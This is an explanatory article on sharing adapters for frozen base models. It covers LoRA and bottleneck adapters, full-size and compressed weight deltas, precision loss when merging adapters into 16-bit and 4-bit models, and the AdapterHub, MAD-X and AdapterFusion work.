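# Sharing adapters for frozen base models: hubs, plug-in libraries and working practice

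## What an adapter is and why it can be shared separately

An adapter is a small set of trained numbers that changes the behaviour of a large AI model without altering the model. Its author can publish it as a separate file, often about a hundredth of the model's size, and anyone with a copy of the same model can download and attach it.

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one). Training adjusts the model's weights, or parameters, which are the numbers it uses to calculate that prediction. Most of the weights are in large matrices by which the network multiplies its internal representation of the text. Nearly all current language models follow the Transformer design, a stack of similar layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward part, which works on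 each position separately.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team at Meta, 2024) divides training into two stages. Pre-training teaches the model a simple task, such as predicting the next word, at massive scale (about 15 trillion tokens for the Llama 3 models). Post-training then tunes the model to follow instructions and improves particular skills. Fine-tuning is the general term for training a pre-trained model further on a smaller, chosen dataset.

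Full fine-tuning may change every weight in a model, so the delta (the new weights minus the old ones) has one number for every weight. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) starts from the storage problem this creates. For GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, each new task meant storing another 350GB, so a hundred tasks took about 35TB.

Adapter methods freeze the original weights, meaning that training uses them but never changes them, and train a small number of other weights. The frozen model is the base model, and many adapters can share it. (Some writers keep "base model" for a model that has had pre-training only. In adapter work a base model may already have gone through post-training, and often has.)

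The meaning of "adapter" has also broadened. Hu and colleagues used the word only for extra layers inserted into a network, and contrasted their own method with these layers. *Adapters* (2023), which describes a software library, uses it for any method that trains few parameters and keeps them modular. The word now means any small set of trained weights that changes a base model's behaviour and is useless without that model.

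### The bottleneck adapter

In *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP*, Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues (2019) inserted two small modules into each layer of BERT, an early Transformer. One module comes after the attention part and the other after the feed-forward part. Each module receives a list of *d* numbers, where *d* is the width of the model. It reduces the list to *m* numbers (the bottleneck), applies a nonlinear function, expands the result back to *d* numbers and adds it to the original list.

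Because the module's input is added back to its output, a module whose weights are close to zero passes its input on almost unchanged. The network therefore begins training as a near copy of the base model. Houlsby and colleagues found that training could fail if the initial network differed too much from the base model.

One module has 2*md* + *d* + *m* parameters. The larger BERT model has 24 layers and a width of 1,024, so with *m* = 64 a module has 132,160 parameters and all 48 modules have 6.3 million, about 2% of the model's 330 million. On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, adapters with a bottleneck size chosen for each task scored 80.0 on average, against 80.4 for full fine-tuning, and added 3.6% of the model's parameters per task. Covering all nine GLUE datasets required 1.3 times as many parameters as one BERT model, compared with nine times for full fine-tuning.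 These results show that the method can work, but they are limited evidence about current systems because they come from classification tasks on a model that is small by today's standards.

Freezing also keeps tasks from interfering with each other, because each task trains only its own parameters. *AdapterHub* (Pfeiffer, Rücklé and colleagues, 2020) points out that more than 99% of the parameters a task needs are the same for everybody, so an author can leave them out of the shared file. By the paper's count, one copy of the smaller BERT model plus 125 adapters takes up about as much disk space as two fully fine-tuned copies.

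### Low-rank adaptation

Inserted layers slow a network down because it has to compute them in sequence with its other layers. Hu and colleagues measured this on a medium-sized GPT-2 model. For a single short input, bottleneck adapters of the Houlsby design raised the time for one pass from 19.8 to 25.8 milliseconds. With 32 longer inputs processed together, the increase was only 3%.

Their alternative, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, inserts no layer. It adds a correction to a weight matrix that is already there:

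W′ = W + sBA

If the frozen matrix W turns a list of *k* numbers into a list of *d* numbers, it has *d* rows and *k* columns. A has *r* rows and *k* columns, and B has *d* rows and *r* columns, so their product BA has the same shape as W. The input passes through W as before. It also passes through A, which reduces it to *r* numbers, and then through B, which expands those to *d* numbers, and the network adds the two results. The inner width *r*, called the rank, determines the adapter's size and how complicated a change it can express. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which has 16.8 million entries, an adapter of rank 16 has 131,072 trained numbers.

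The factor *s* sets the strength of the correction. Hu and colleagues define it as α/*r*, where α is a constant the adapter's author picks. They start B at zero and A at random values, so BA is zero and the adapted model is identical to the base model when training begins. A later variant divides α by the square root of *r* rather than by *r*, as Hugging Face's *LoRA* guide explains. With α and *r* both at 16, the original rule gives *s* = 1 and the variant gives *s* = 4. Anyone who receives the file needs to know which rule the author used, because they can't tell from the two matrices.

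Hu and colleagues hypothesized that such a small correction is enough because the change a model needs for a new task has a low "intrinsic rank", even though the model's own matrices do not. *LoRA Without Regret* (Schulman and others at Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning at ranks from 1 to 512. LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized sets of instruction and reasoning data. In reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, it did so even at low ranks. It fell behind when the training data exceeded the adapter's capacity.

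Hugging Face's *Introducing harness adapters* (2026) describes a LoRA adapter trained by reinforcement learning inside a harness, the program that runs a model as an agent and gives it tools. With the base model Qwen3.8-27B frozen, the adapter raised the score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, from 39% to 55% and cut average use from 2,900 tokens per task to 1,500. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (Li, Zhang and Giannakis, 2026) calls LoRA the de facto standard for this kind of fine-tuning.

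The file is useless without W, because sBA is only a correction to W. The file usually has no table for turning tokens into numbers and no attention or feed-forward matrices of its own, so it cannot generate text by itself. It also needs the particular W it was trained with, because A and B were learned with that W in place. Pfeiffer and colleagues make the same point about bottleneck adapters, which work only with the model they were trained on. Applying an adapter to a different model, or to another version of the same model, is a base mismatch. A mismatch may not cause an error message, because the computation still runs if the matrices have the same shapes, but the output will be wrong or worse.

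Since BA has the same shape as W, one can also add it to W permanently. The result is a merged model, a full checkpoint (a saved set of all the weights) that runs without a separate adapter. Microsoft's *HARC* page offers small adapters for people who have the base model and merged models for people who want a model that is ready to run.

### How large the file is

Llama-3.1-8B, which Meta released in July 2024, has 32 layers and a width of 4,096, which expands to 14,336 in the feed-forward part. Attention uses 32 heads, parallel units of 128 numbers each, but only 8 heads for the keys and values, so the keys and the values each have a width of 1,024. Each layer has seven weight matrices, called projections, to which an author can apply LoRA. For each projection, A and B together hold (input width + output width) × *r* numbers.

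| Projection | Input width | Output width | Numbers in A and B, per unit of rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 4,096 | 4,096 | 8,192 |
| Key | 4,096 | 1,024 | 5,120 |
| Value | 4,096 | 1,024 | 5,120 |
| Output | 4,096 | 4,096 | 8,192 |
| Gate | 4,096 | 14,336 | 18,432 |
| Up | 4,096 | 14,336 | 18,432 |
| Down | 14,336 | 4,096 | 18,432 |
| One layer | | | 81,920 |

Across 32 layers, the adapter has 2,621,440 parameters per unit of rank, or 41,943,040 at rank 16. Stored as 32-bit numbers, at four bytes each, they take up 168 MB (160 MiB). The base model has about 8.03 billion parameters at two bytes each, or 16 GB, which is about 96 times as much. A full delta at the base model's precision would also take 16 GB.

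Real files are consistent with this. Wang's adapter for this model, *llama-3.1-8b-test-lora*, has a 168 MB weights file. The size alone does not determine the rank, because rank 32 in 16-bit numbers gives the same total. The choice of layers affects the size as much as the rank does. PEFT, Hugging Face's widely used software for adapters, by default applies LoRA only to the query and value projections, which at rank 16 gives a 27 MB file.

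A second, much smaller file, the adapter configuration, is 740 bytes long in Wang's case. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *lora adapter* guide, it records the base model, the rank, α and the target layers, so users don't have to guess them.

### From training to use

The author trains an adapter and publishes it on a hub, a website that stores, indexes and serves model files. Each repository on the hub has a page and a version history. A fixed version of a repository is called a revision and has a commit hash that identifies it, such as 27ee59b for Wang's files. A plug-in library such as PEFT inserts adapters into an existing model, and saves, loads and switches them. The user downloads an adapter and attaches it to a copy of the base model. An operator, who runs a model for other people, decides which adapters to accept. Operators can also answer requests for many adapters from one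 loaded copy of the base model, which is called multi-adapter serving. Schulman names vLLM and SGLang as two programs that do this.

*Magnus LoRA Adapter*, a small hobby project by the Hugging Face user vynr1504, involved most of these parties. vynr1504 wanted a model that predicts the chess champion Magnus Carlsen's moves, and collected 2,145 of them, each paired with the position on the board. The base model was a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with its weights stored in 4 bits each to save memory. With LoRA on all seven projections, and rank and α both set to 16, training ran for 269 steps and changed 41,943,040 parameters, the number calculated above. The plug-in library saved only those parameters. According to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, a saved adapter checkpoint contains the adapter's weights and configuration but not the base model. vynr1504 uploaded these two files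 to Hugging Face's hub, along with the tokenizer (which splits text into tokens) and the template for formatting a conversation. To use the adapter, a user loads the base model, then gives PEFT the adapter's name, and PEFT downloads the files and inserts A and B. An operator can also start a vLLM server with one command from the adapter's hub page.

Even this simple case leaves a user with questions about the base model and the adapter's accuracy. The page names the 4-bit Instruct copy as the base model, but the hub's family tree traces the adapter back to plain Llama-3.1-8B, which has not had the same post-training. The author reports the training loss (the error on the training examples) but no test of how often the adapter predicts Carlsen's move. Chess-specific evaluation is listed as future work.

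### Chronology

- **2019:** Houlsby and colleagues train bottleneck adapters on a frozen BERT.
- **2020:** Pfeiffer and colleagues launch AdapterHub, a website and library for exchanging adapters.
- **2021:** Hu and colleagues introduce LoRA.
- **October 2023:** Chen, Ye and colleagues describe Punica, a system for serving many LoRA adapters together.
- **November 2023:** The *Adapters* library brings a broad family of methods under one interface.
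- **September 2025:** Schulman reports that LoRA matches full fine-tuning in most post-training settings.
- **April 2026:** Li and colleagues survey dozens of LoRA variants.
- **November 2026:** Hugging Face publishes separate adapters that fit one base model to three different agent harnesses.

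## Choosing between an adapter, a delta and a merged model

An adapter is the most flexible form to publish, because its author can later merge it into the base model or publish the product sBA as a delta. Converting a fully fine-tuned model into a small adapter is harder, because the adapter can usually only approximate it.

The table compares the forms for Llama-3.1-8B. The adapter has rank 16 on all seven projections, and the size of the compressed delta comes from *Per-Axis Weight Deltas for Frequent Model Updates* (2025). The last row shows a merged model after quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits so that the model fits on a smaller machine. Ollama, for example, runs models on personal computers and uses the GGUF file format.

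| Form | Size | What the user must already have | Speed in use | Can the user switch it off? | Software that accepts it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter | 168 MB | The exact base model | Somewhat slower than the base | Yes | PEFT, vLLM and others that support the method |
| Full-size delta | 16 GB | The exact base model, and memory to add the two | Same as the base, once added | Only by reloading the base | A conversion script, then anything that runs the base |
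| One-bit delta | 3 GB | The exact base model | Same as the base, once added | Yes, if the software keeps it separate | The compression method's own code |
| Merged checkpoint | 16 GB | Nothing else | Same as the base | No | Anything that runs the base |
| 4-bit merged file | 4 to 5 GB | Nothing else | Often faster than 16-bit | No | Programs that read the particular 4-bit format |

An unmerged LoRA adapter slows the model somewhat because it adds multiplications for every token. Merging removes this slowdown. *Scale-QLoRA* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured it in a single run on a 4-bit base model, where reading the prompt took 5.6% longer and generating the answer took 24% longer.

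Software support for adapters is also less consistent than the table suggests. hemlang's *Inkling-Small-Hemlock-SFT-LoRA* adapts a 266-billion-parameter model to a programming language called Hemlock. hemlang published it in the raw format of Tinker, the training service that produced it, because converting it to PEFT's format would have tripled its size. Running it locally therefore requires a program that reads Tinker's files.

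### When LoRA matches full fine-tuning

Publishing an adapter makes sense only if it works about as well as full fine-tuning would have. Schulman found that it does in most post-training settings. The comparison used log loss, which is lower when the model gives more probability to the correct next token. When a dataset was too large for the adapter, the loss kept falling, but more slowly than with full fine-tuning.

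LoRA on the attention matrices alone did worse than LoRA on all the matrices, even when Schulman raised the rank of the attention-only adapter until both had the same number of parameters. This counts against PEFT's default of adapting only the query and value projections. In some settings, a large batch size (the number of examples processed before each update) also hurt LoRA more than it hurt full fine-tuning, and raising the rank did not help.

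Hugging Face's guide to reproducing Schulman's experiments recommends rank 256 for supervised training on datasets of post-training size, and ranks from 1 to 32 for reinforcement learning. For Llama-3.1-8B in 32-bit numbers, the author would have to publish 2.7 GB for a rank-256 adapter, nearly as much as for the one-bit delta, but only 10 MB for a rank-1 adapter. The guide says low ranks are enough for reinforcement learning because each attempt yields roughly one bit of information, so the adapter has little to store. Hugging Face trained a rank-1 adapter for SmolLM3-3B on mathematics problems for 500 steps, and its average reward followed the curve for full fine-tuning. The adapter's learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was ten times higher.

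Later work mostly agrees about reinforcement learning. *Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracked the effective rank of adapters, roughly the number of independent directions an update uses. It fell during reinforcement learning at every learning rate in the study. Among models that benefited from supervised training, a growing effective rank went with better results. *SRPO* (2026) used a related method, in which the model learns from its own attempts with feedback on every token, and reports that a rank-128 adapter reached 97.8% of full fine-tuning's accuracy on AIME 2024, a 30-question mathematics competition. *PeRL* (2025) compared more than a dozen adapter methods on mathematical reasoning and found several variants consistently better than plain LoRA. One of them, DoRA, which trains the size and direction of the weights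 separately, averaged 46.6%, against 44.9% for full fine-tuning.

The evidence on supervised training conflicts. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) reviews earlier comparisons, including one that used the same training procedure for both methods, chose checkpoints on separate data and repeated each run 10 to 20 times. In that comparison, LoRA trailed by 0.7 to 1.9 percentage points on tasks with more than 1,000 training examples. The review also covers work by Biderman and colleagues (2024) on Llama-2-7B, where LoRA at ranks 16 and 64 fell short in both instruction tuning and continued pre-training. Rank 256 closed the gap only for instruction tuning.

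A point or two may not matter to an author who wants a small file, but *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank* (2026) reports a gap that would. In one experiment, Qwen3-8B was trained on 2,700 conversations to handle insurance claims, and another model graded the results. Full fine-tuning scored 4.47 for task success, while a rank-128 adapter scored only 2.10. This is hard to reconcile with Schulman's finding, since 2,700 conversations is not a large dataset.

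The learning rate is one possible explanation. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) notes that LoRA is more sensitive to it than full fine-tuning, and Schulman swept over learning rates to avoid an unfair comparison. Another is that log loss averages over tokens, while a procedure fails if any one step fails. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 20-step procedure 82% of the time, but one that gets each step right 97% of the time completes it only 54% of the time. Two models could therefore have similar losses but very different completion rates, so an author whose adapter has to follow long procedures should test whole procedures.

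For image models, *LoRA Enhanced Contrastive Learning with SAS Vision Transformers* (2026) tested LoRA ranks from 2 to 64 on networks of 21.6 million and 300 million parameters. LoRA showed no clear difference from full fine-tuning on either network, and ranks above 4 brought no benefit. Repeating every run three times removed an earlier sign, based on single runs, that LoRA needed a large network to match full fine-tuning. The uncertainty for the smaller network was wide, at ±0.151 on a score of about 0.6, so the two methods could still differ on that network.

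The available GPU memory often determines the choice. Full fine-tuning needs about 16 GB per billion parameters, or 128 GB for an 8-billion-parameter model, according to a rule of thumb in Li and colleagues' survey of LoRA.

### Full-size deltas

The best-known full-size deltas were published in spring 2023 for legal reasons. Meta had released its first LLaMA models under a non-commercial licence that did not let other people redistribute the weights. LMSYS, a research group, fine-tuned LLaMA on conversations that users had shared online to make Vicuna. On 30 March 2023 it published the difference between Vicuna's weights and LLaMA's, and it explained in its FastChat documentation that it did this to comply with the licence.

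A user first had to obtain the LLaMA weights and convert them to Hugging Face's format. A FastChat script then downloaded the delta, added each of its values to the corresponding LLaMA weight and saved a complete Vicuna checkpoint. For the 13-billion-parameter version, this needed about 60 GB of CPU memory, although a slower option that split the weight files kept the peak below 16 GB.

The delta saved no space. The three weight files in LMSYS's *vicuna-13b-delta-v1.1* add up to 26 GB, the same as 13 billion weights at two bytes each, so users needed two downloads of that size to get one model. The delta was also easy to misuse because its files have the same layout as a normal model, and LMSYS's *Vicuna Model Card* opens with a warning that people cannot use it directly. Even with the right delta, users who had converted LLaMA with an old version of the software could run into tokenizer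 problems.

CarperAI also published StableVicuna as a delta on the same base. LMSYS switched to merged weights with Vicuna 1.3 in June 2023, while still using the first LLaMA, and moved to Llama 2 in August. Where the licence allows a full checkpoint, there is little reason to publish a full-size delta, because it is just as large and gives the user more work.

### Compressed deltas

A delta is more attractive when it is much smaller than the model. Fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly, and these small changes can be stored more crudely than the weights themselves. *DeltaZip* (2023) used this to compress the deltas of fully fine-tuned models about tenfold and serve many of them from one base model, with 2 to 12 times the throughput. *Enhancing Delta Compression in LLMs via SVD-based Quantization Error Minimization* (2025) describes DeltaZip and another early method, GPT-Zip,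 as needing at least two bits per number.

Liu, Xiao and colleagues got down to one bit in *BitDelta* (2024). For each weight matrix, the method works as follows:

1. Subtract the base weights from the fine-tuned weights to get the delta, Δ.
2. Keep only the sign of each entry of Δ, which takes one bit.
3. Choose one scale, α, for the whole matrix. The value with the smallest squared error is the average absolute size of the entries.
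4. Adjust all the scales together so that the compressed model's outputs match those of the fine-tuned model.

If four entries of Δ are 0.003, −0.001, 0.002 and −0.004, then α is 0.0025 and the stored delta amounts to 0.0025, −0.0025, 0.0025 and −0.0025. Each entry keeps its sign, but all four now have the same size. To use the model, software adds α times the signs to the base weights.

The fourth step takes little compute because it adjusts only one number per matrix, the scale. Liu and colleagues used 700 short text samples, and adjusting the scales of a 70-billion-parameter model took about 10 minutes. With adjusted scales, the compressed models scored within one or two points of the originals on TruthfulQA (factual questions) and GSM8K (school mathematics).

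BitDelta compresses weights to one bit each, but only in the matrices inside the Transformer layers, so its delta for Llama-3.1-8B is only about 5 times smaller than the 16-bit checkpoint, not 16 times. Those matrices have 6.98 billion weights and shrink to 0.87 GB. The tables that convert tokens to numbers and back have another 1.05 billion weights, which take up 2.1 GB at two bytes each. The saving is larger for models in which these tables are a smaller share, and reaches 7.8 times for Phi-4. *Per-Axis Weight Deltas for Frequent Model Updates* replaces BitDelta's single scale with one for each row or column, which adds almost nothing to the delta's size. Applying its delta to a base model already in memory took 0.80 seconds, compared with 2.08 seconds to load the full fine-tuned checkpoint.

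Delta compression works less well on models that have learned a lot in fine-tuning. *Delta-CoMe* reports that BitDelta failed on mathematics and code. According to the summary in *Skill Weaving* (2026), Delta-CoMe instead splits the delta into components and stores them at different precisions according to their importance. *D-QRELO* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on more data makes the delta larger and less regular, and that existing compression methods then fail. Its method keeps a one-bit delta and adds a low-rank correction for the remaining error, in effect a LoRA on top of BitDelta. The good early results may therefore not carry over to a heavily trained model.

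### Merging and rounding

In exact arithmetic, a merged model gives the same output as the base model with the adapter attached. But a computer has to round each merged weight to a number that the storage format can hold. In BF16, the usual 16-bit format, neighbouring numbers differ by roughly 0.4% to 0.8% of the weight. If the adapter changes a weight by less than half that gap, rounding returns the weight to its original value.

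Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan (2026), in *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks*, measured how much of a deliberately small adapter's update was lost in merging it into Nvidia's 120-billion-parameter Nemotron-3.5. The median update to a weight was 1.5% of one BF16 step, and merging changed only 2.6% of the weights. Those were mostly the weights with the largest updates, and each moved by at least a full step, so the merged change had 34% of the trained update's overall size. But it pointed in a rather different direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.26 to the trained update (1 means the same direction and 0 an unrelated one).

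They also trained an ordinary LoRA adapter on the same data and merged it. The merged model scored 63.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, barely above the base model's 63.3 in the same set-up. An adapter trained with the rounding included at every step, so that training could work with whatever survived it, scored 69.1. Both scores are for merged models, so they don't show how good the ordinary adapter was before merging, or exactly how much of the shortfall came from rounding.

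A 4-bit format has far larger steps between values. Nvidia's NVFP4 can store only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, with a plus or minus sign, multiplied by a scale that 16 neighbouring weights share. With a scale of 0.01, the nearest storable values to a weight of 0.02 are 0.015 and 0.03, so the weight must fall by 0.0025 or rise by 0.005 before it rounds to a different value. The adapter for Nemotron changes a typical weight by about one part in 11,000, which here is 0.000002, more than a thousand times too small to change the stored value. When Sandha and colleagues merged this adapter into Nvidia's low-precision release of the model, none of the 4-bit weights changed.

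Simple rounding therefore returns such a weight to its old value, provided that the old value was already on the 4-bit grid and the shared scale stays the same. The adapter can still matter when software keeps it separate, because the software then computes sBA at higher precision, and thousands of tiny changes can add up in each output. Li, Wang and colleagues merged adapters into four models that were already in 4-bit form and found that not every merge failed. The task in this table, Banking77, is to sort bank customers' questions into 77 categories.

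| Model and format | Base accuracy | With adapter, before merging | After simple merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, NVFP4 | 49.2% | 93.0% | 55.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, NVFP4 | 69.6% | 92.8% | 69.5% |
| gpt-oss-120B, MXFP4 | 73.9% | 91.7% | 90.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, MXFP4 | 60.6% | 96.0% | 94.0% |

The two NVFP4 models lost most or all of what they had learned, while the two MXFP4 models lost very little. Yet on gpt-oss-120B the adapter's median entry was 45 to 200 times smaller than the distance to the nearest rounding boundary, so judging by size alone, one would have expected a failure there too. The merge worked because the rounding rule picked a new shared scale for 30.2% of the blocks, which allowed all the weights in those blocks to change. Li, Wang and colleagues checked this by merging only those blocks, which gave 89.6% accuracy on a test where the full merge gave 89.4%.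 Merging only the other blocks gave 74.7%, within 0.1 points of the base model.

A more careful search for quantization scales can lose more of the adapter's change. If the search minimizes the error in the weights, the best 4-bit approximation to the base plus a tiny change is usually the base itself. GPTQ, a quantization method that uses sample data and adjusts later weights to offset earlier rounding errors, kept 94% of the adapter's gain on Llama-3.1-8B.

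Many authors start from a 16-bit base instead, merge the adapter and quantize afterwards. The base weights then lie anywhere between the 4-bit values, and some are close to a rounding boundary. If an adapter shifts weights by 1% of a step, about one weight in a hundred crosses a boundary and moves 100 times too far, while the rest don't move at all. The average change is right but very noisy. *DAQ* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports a problem of this kind in an 8-bit pilot, where standard quantization removed a style the model had learned in post-training. Choosing the quantization that best preserved the direction of the delta recovered the style.

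Authors can also design the adapter for merging from the start. *QA-LoRA* (2023) restricts an adapter so that it can be merged exactly into the zero-points, the offsets that some integer formats store alongside the weights. NVFP4 and MXFP4 have no zero-points, so *Scale-QLoRA* trains the shared scales instead and leaves the 4-bit values unchanged.

Leaving the adapter unmerged avoids rounding the weights but has other risks. On a smaller model of the same family, Sandha and colleagues found that 16-bit rounding during serving reduced an unmerged adapter to between 40% and 50% of its proper strength. With an earlier adapter for the 120-billion-parameter model, the vLLM server skipped 80 of the 232 adapted matrices without an error message. hemlang keeps the Hemlock adapter separate from the model's 4-bit expert layers on the grounds that merging would destroy the adapter. The precaution is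 sensible, but hemlang hasn't measured the loss.

### Which form to publish

For most LoRA projects the adapter should be the main release, since it is small and anyone can make the other forms from it. A merged model also helps people who want something that runs straight away, but its author needs to test it as a separate model. The most informative test runs the same questions through the base model, the unmerged adapter and the final merged file, all in the same software.

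| Situation | Publish | Check first |
|---|---|---|
| Users have the base model, or want to switch between variants | Adapter | That the serving software applies it to every target layer |
| Users want one model that runs in standard software | Merged 16-bit checkpoint, plus the adapter | Merged model against unmerged adapter |
| Users run models on their own computers | 4-bit merged file, plus the adapter | The 4-bit file itself, on the task the adapter is for |
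| The base model is available only in 4 bits | Unmerged adapter, or one trained for merging | Accuracy after merging, if anyone will merge it |
| Full fine-tuning, one version | Full checkpoint | Whether a LoRA adapter would have done as well |
| Full fine-tuning, many versions of one base | Compressed deltas | Mathematics, code and other skills that took heavy training |
| Full fine-tuning, and the licence forbids sharing the base weights | Delta, compressed if quality allows | That a user can rebuild the model from the published instructions |

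## Sharing through a purpose-built hub: AdapterHub and the early plug-in libraries

Before 2020, there was no obvious place to publish an adapter. Pfeiffer and colleagues built AdapterHub because researchers rarely released adapters individually, and the few that existed were hard to reuse. Each one depended on a particular base model, task and language, and the designs differed in small ways, such as where in a layer the new module went. AdapterHub consisted of a library that inserted adapters into models and a website that listed them.

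### The path of one adapter

The library was a modified copy of Transformers, Hugging Face's Python library for loading and running models. Pfeiffer and colleagues wrote the adapter code as mixins, small classes whose functions the existing model classes inherited. A researcher could therefore use adapters by adding two lines to an old training script. A configuration file set the adapters' position, bottleneck size and activation function, with presets for three published designs.

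The paper's example is an adapter for SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative. The base model is RoBERTa-base, a close relative of BERT.

1. The author loads RoBERTa-base and adds an adapter called "sst-2" with the preset "pfeiffer", which puts one bottleneck module in each layer.
2. A second command freezes the base model. The author then trains the adapter together with a prediction head, a small output layer that turns the model's internal numbers into labels.
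3. The library saves the adapter's weights and configuration. The author zips them, uploads the zip file to a public server, fills in an information card with the link and sends the card to AdapterHub's GitHub repository as a pull request (a proposed change).
4. If the card passes the automatic checks, the website rebuilds itself with the new adapter included.
5. A user finds the adapter by browsing from task to dataset, then picks a base model and sees only the adapters that fit it. The site gives sample code, and one line of it downloads the files and "stitches" the adapter into the user's copy of RoBERTa-base.
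6. The user runs the model on new sentences, with "sst-2" as the active adapter.

Uploading the prediction head was optional. Without the head, another researcher could still build on the adapter but could not immediately use it to classify reviews.

The cards were YAML files, plain text with named fields. They recorded the link to the weights, the contributor's details, the dataset, the adapter's architecture and a description of the training. AdapterHub (2020) also had separate cards for tasks, subtasks and architectures, so contributors chose a task from a shared list or added theirs if it was missing. A command-line tool helped them package an adapter and check a card before sending it.

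Pfeiffer and colleagues describe automatic checks on submissions but no human review. A maintainer normally has to accept a pull request, and could look at the adapter first. But the automatic checks were for filled-in cards and packaged files, so an inaccurate adapter with a correct card could presumably pass them.

A full adapter name looked like sentiment/sst-2@ukp, which gives the task, the dataset and the contributor (here UKP, the Darmstadt laboratory behind AdapterHub). Users could also type just "sst-2" as long as only one adapter matched, so a short name could stop working when somebody contributed a second match. The name did not include the base model, because the user had already loaded it. In the paper, "sst-2" is an adapter for RoBERTa-base, while in AdapterHub's *Loading Pre-Trained Adapters* the same name loads one for BERT.

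The files were small by current standards. Depending on the bottleneck size, they ranged from 0.9 to 28 MB for the smaller BERT and RoBERTa models and from 3.2 to 97 MB for the larger ones. On eight GLUE tasks, the one-module design averaged 83.3, Houlsby's two-module design 83.6 and full fine-tuning 83.1. The one-module design beat full fine-tuning only because of its result on RTE, a test of judging whether one sentence follows from another. On the other seven tasks, it averaged 0.4 points lower.

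### Reusing a task adapter in another language

A public collection is more useful if people can combine its adapters. *MAD-X* (Pfeiffer, Vulić and colleagues, 2020) stacks a language adapter and a task adapter in every layer of XLM-R, a model pre-trained on 100 languages.

Their main task was named-entity recognition (NER), which means marking the names of people, places and organizations in a text. Training for it requires labelled sentences, which are plentiful in English and scarce in a language like Quechua. Quechua was not among XLM-R's 100 languages either. The method for getting from English to Quechua is as follows:

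1. Train an English and a Quechua language adapter on unlabelled Wikipedia text, by hiding some of the words and having the model predict them.
2. Attach the English adapter and freeze it. Put a new NER adapter on top of it in each layer and train only that one, on labelled English sentences.
3. Replace the English adapter with the Quechua one, keep the NER adapter, and run the model on Quechua text.

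This works only if the base model stays frozen during the NER training, since otherwise the Quechua adapter would no longer fit it. Within a layer, the two adapters compute

LA = U·ReLU(D·h) + r

TA = U′·ReLU(D′·LA) + r

Here h is the layer's normalized output and r is the output of its feed-forward part. D and D′ are the reducing matrices of the two bottlenecks, U and U′ are the expanding ones, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. The task adapter takes the language adapter's output, LA, as its input but adds its result to r, not to LA, so the language adapter affects later layers only through the task adapter. Pfeiffer and colleagues also tried adding the result to LA, but this did worse in early experiments.

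XLM-R's vocabulary also fits many smaller languages badly. *MAD-X* therefore adds an invertible adapter just after the table that turns tokens into numbers, and its exact inverse before the output. It splits each token's numbers into halves e₁ and e₂ and computes

o₁ = e₁ + F(e₂)

o₂ = e₂ + G(o₁)

F and G are small trained networks. Subtracting in the opposite order, first e₂ = o₂ − G(o₁) and then e₁ = o₁ − F(e₂), undoes the calculation, so the model can use the same weights at its input and output. The user swaps this adapter together with the language adapter.

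The experiments used 16 languages, each as both source and target. Results are F1 scores averaged over all 16 targets. F1 penalizes both missed and false names.

| Method | From English | Average over 16 source languages |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning on the source language | 44.2 | 32.6 |
| The same, after training the whole model on target-language text | 54.8 | 35.2 |
| Task adapter alone | 44.5 | 29.8 |
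| Task and language adapters | 52.3 | 37.6 |
| Task, language and invertible adapters | 55.0 | 38.2 |

Most of the gain came from the language adapters. From English, though, the full stack was only 0.2 points better than training the whole model on target-language text first, and from Chinese it scored lower, 47.3 against 54.7. In these cases, the main advantage of adapters is that they are small and reusable. Training the whole model produces another 270 million parameters for every target language, while a language adapter and its invertible adapter have about 7.4 million together.

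Stacking also reduces the number of adapters to train. Covering sixteen languages and three tasks takes 19 sets of adapters, compared with 48 if each combination is trained separately. Pfeiffer and colleagues reused the same language adapters for three tasks. On a test of cause and effect, the stack did best, with particular gains for Haitian Creole and Quechua, which XLM-R had not seen in pre-training. On question answering in widely spoken languages, it was about as good as ordinary fine-tuning.

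A task adapter made in this way is harder to share because it depends on more than its base model. It was trained on the output of a language adapter for English, so a user who attaches it to XLM-R alone gives it inputs it was not trained on. Its card therefore has to include the name of the language adapter that belongs underneath.

### Learned mixing of adapters

Stacking requires the user to know which adapters belong together. In *AdapterFusion*, Pfeiffer, Kamath and colleagues (2020) had the model learn how to mix them. They trained one adapter for each of 16 tasks, then froze all 16 along with the base model, BERT-base. For each target task, they trained a fusion layer that combines the adapters' outputs.

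The fusion layer works like attention. At each token, it computes a query from the output of the transformer layer's feed-forward part and a key from each adapter's output. Adapters whose keys match the query better get more weight, and the weights add up to 1. The fusion layer then multiplies each adapter's output by a value matrix, which initially leaves it almost unchanged, and takes the weighted sum of the results. The mix of adapters can therefore differ from one token to the next.

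Average accuracy over the 16 tasks was 75.5% for full fine-tuning, 76.1% for single adapters and 77.3% with fusion. The improvement over single adapters was concentrated in three small datasets:

| Dataset | Single adapter | With fusion |
|---|---|---|
| CB (does a sentence follow from a text?) | 86.1% | 92.1% |
| RTE (does one sentence follow from another?) | 71.0% | 76.8% |
| MRPC (do two sentences mean the same?) | 85.2% | 90.3% |
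| MNLI (a large dataset similar to RTE) | 84.3% | 84.3% |
| Winogrande (what does a pronoun refer to?) | 61.1% | 60.2% |

CB, RTE and MRPC account for more than four fifths of the total gain. They relied heavily on the adapters for MNLI and for QQP, a large collection of paired questions. This is good evidence that somebody with little data can benefit from adapters trained on related tasks. It's weaker evidence for combining adapters from unrelated contributors, because one team trained all 16 adapters with the same design on the same base model. The scores also come from development sets, which researchers use while tuning a method, and CB's scores varied by several points between runs.

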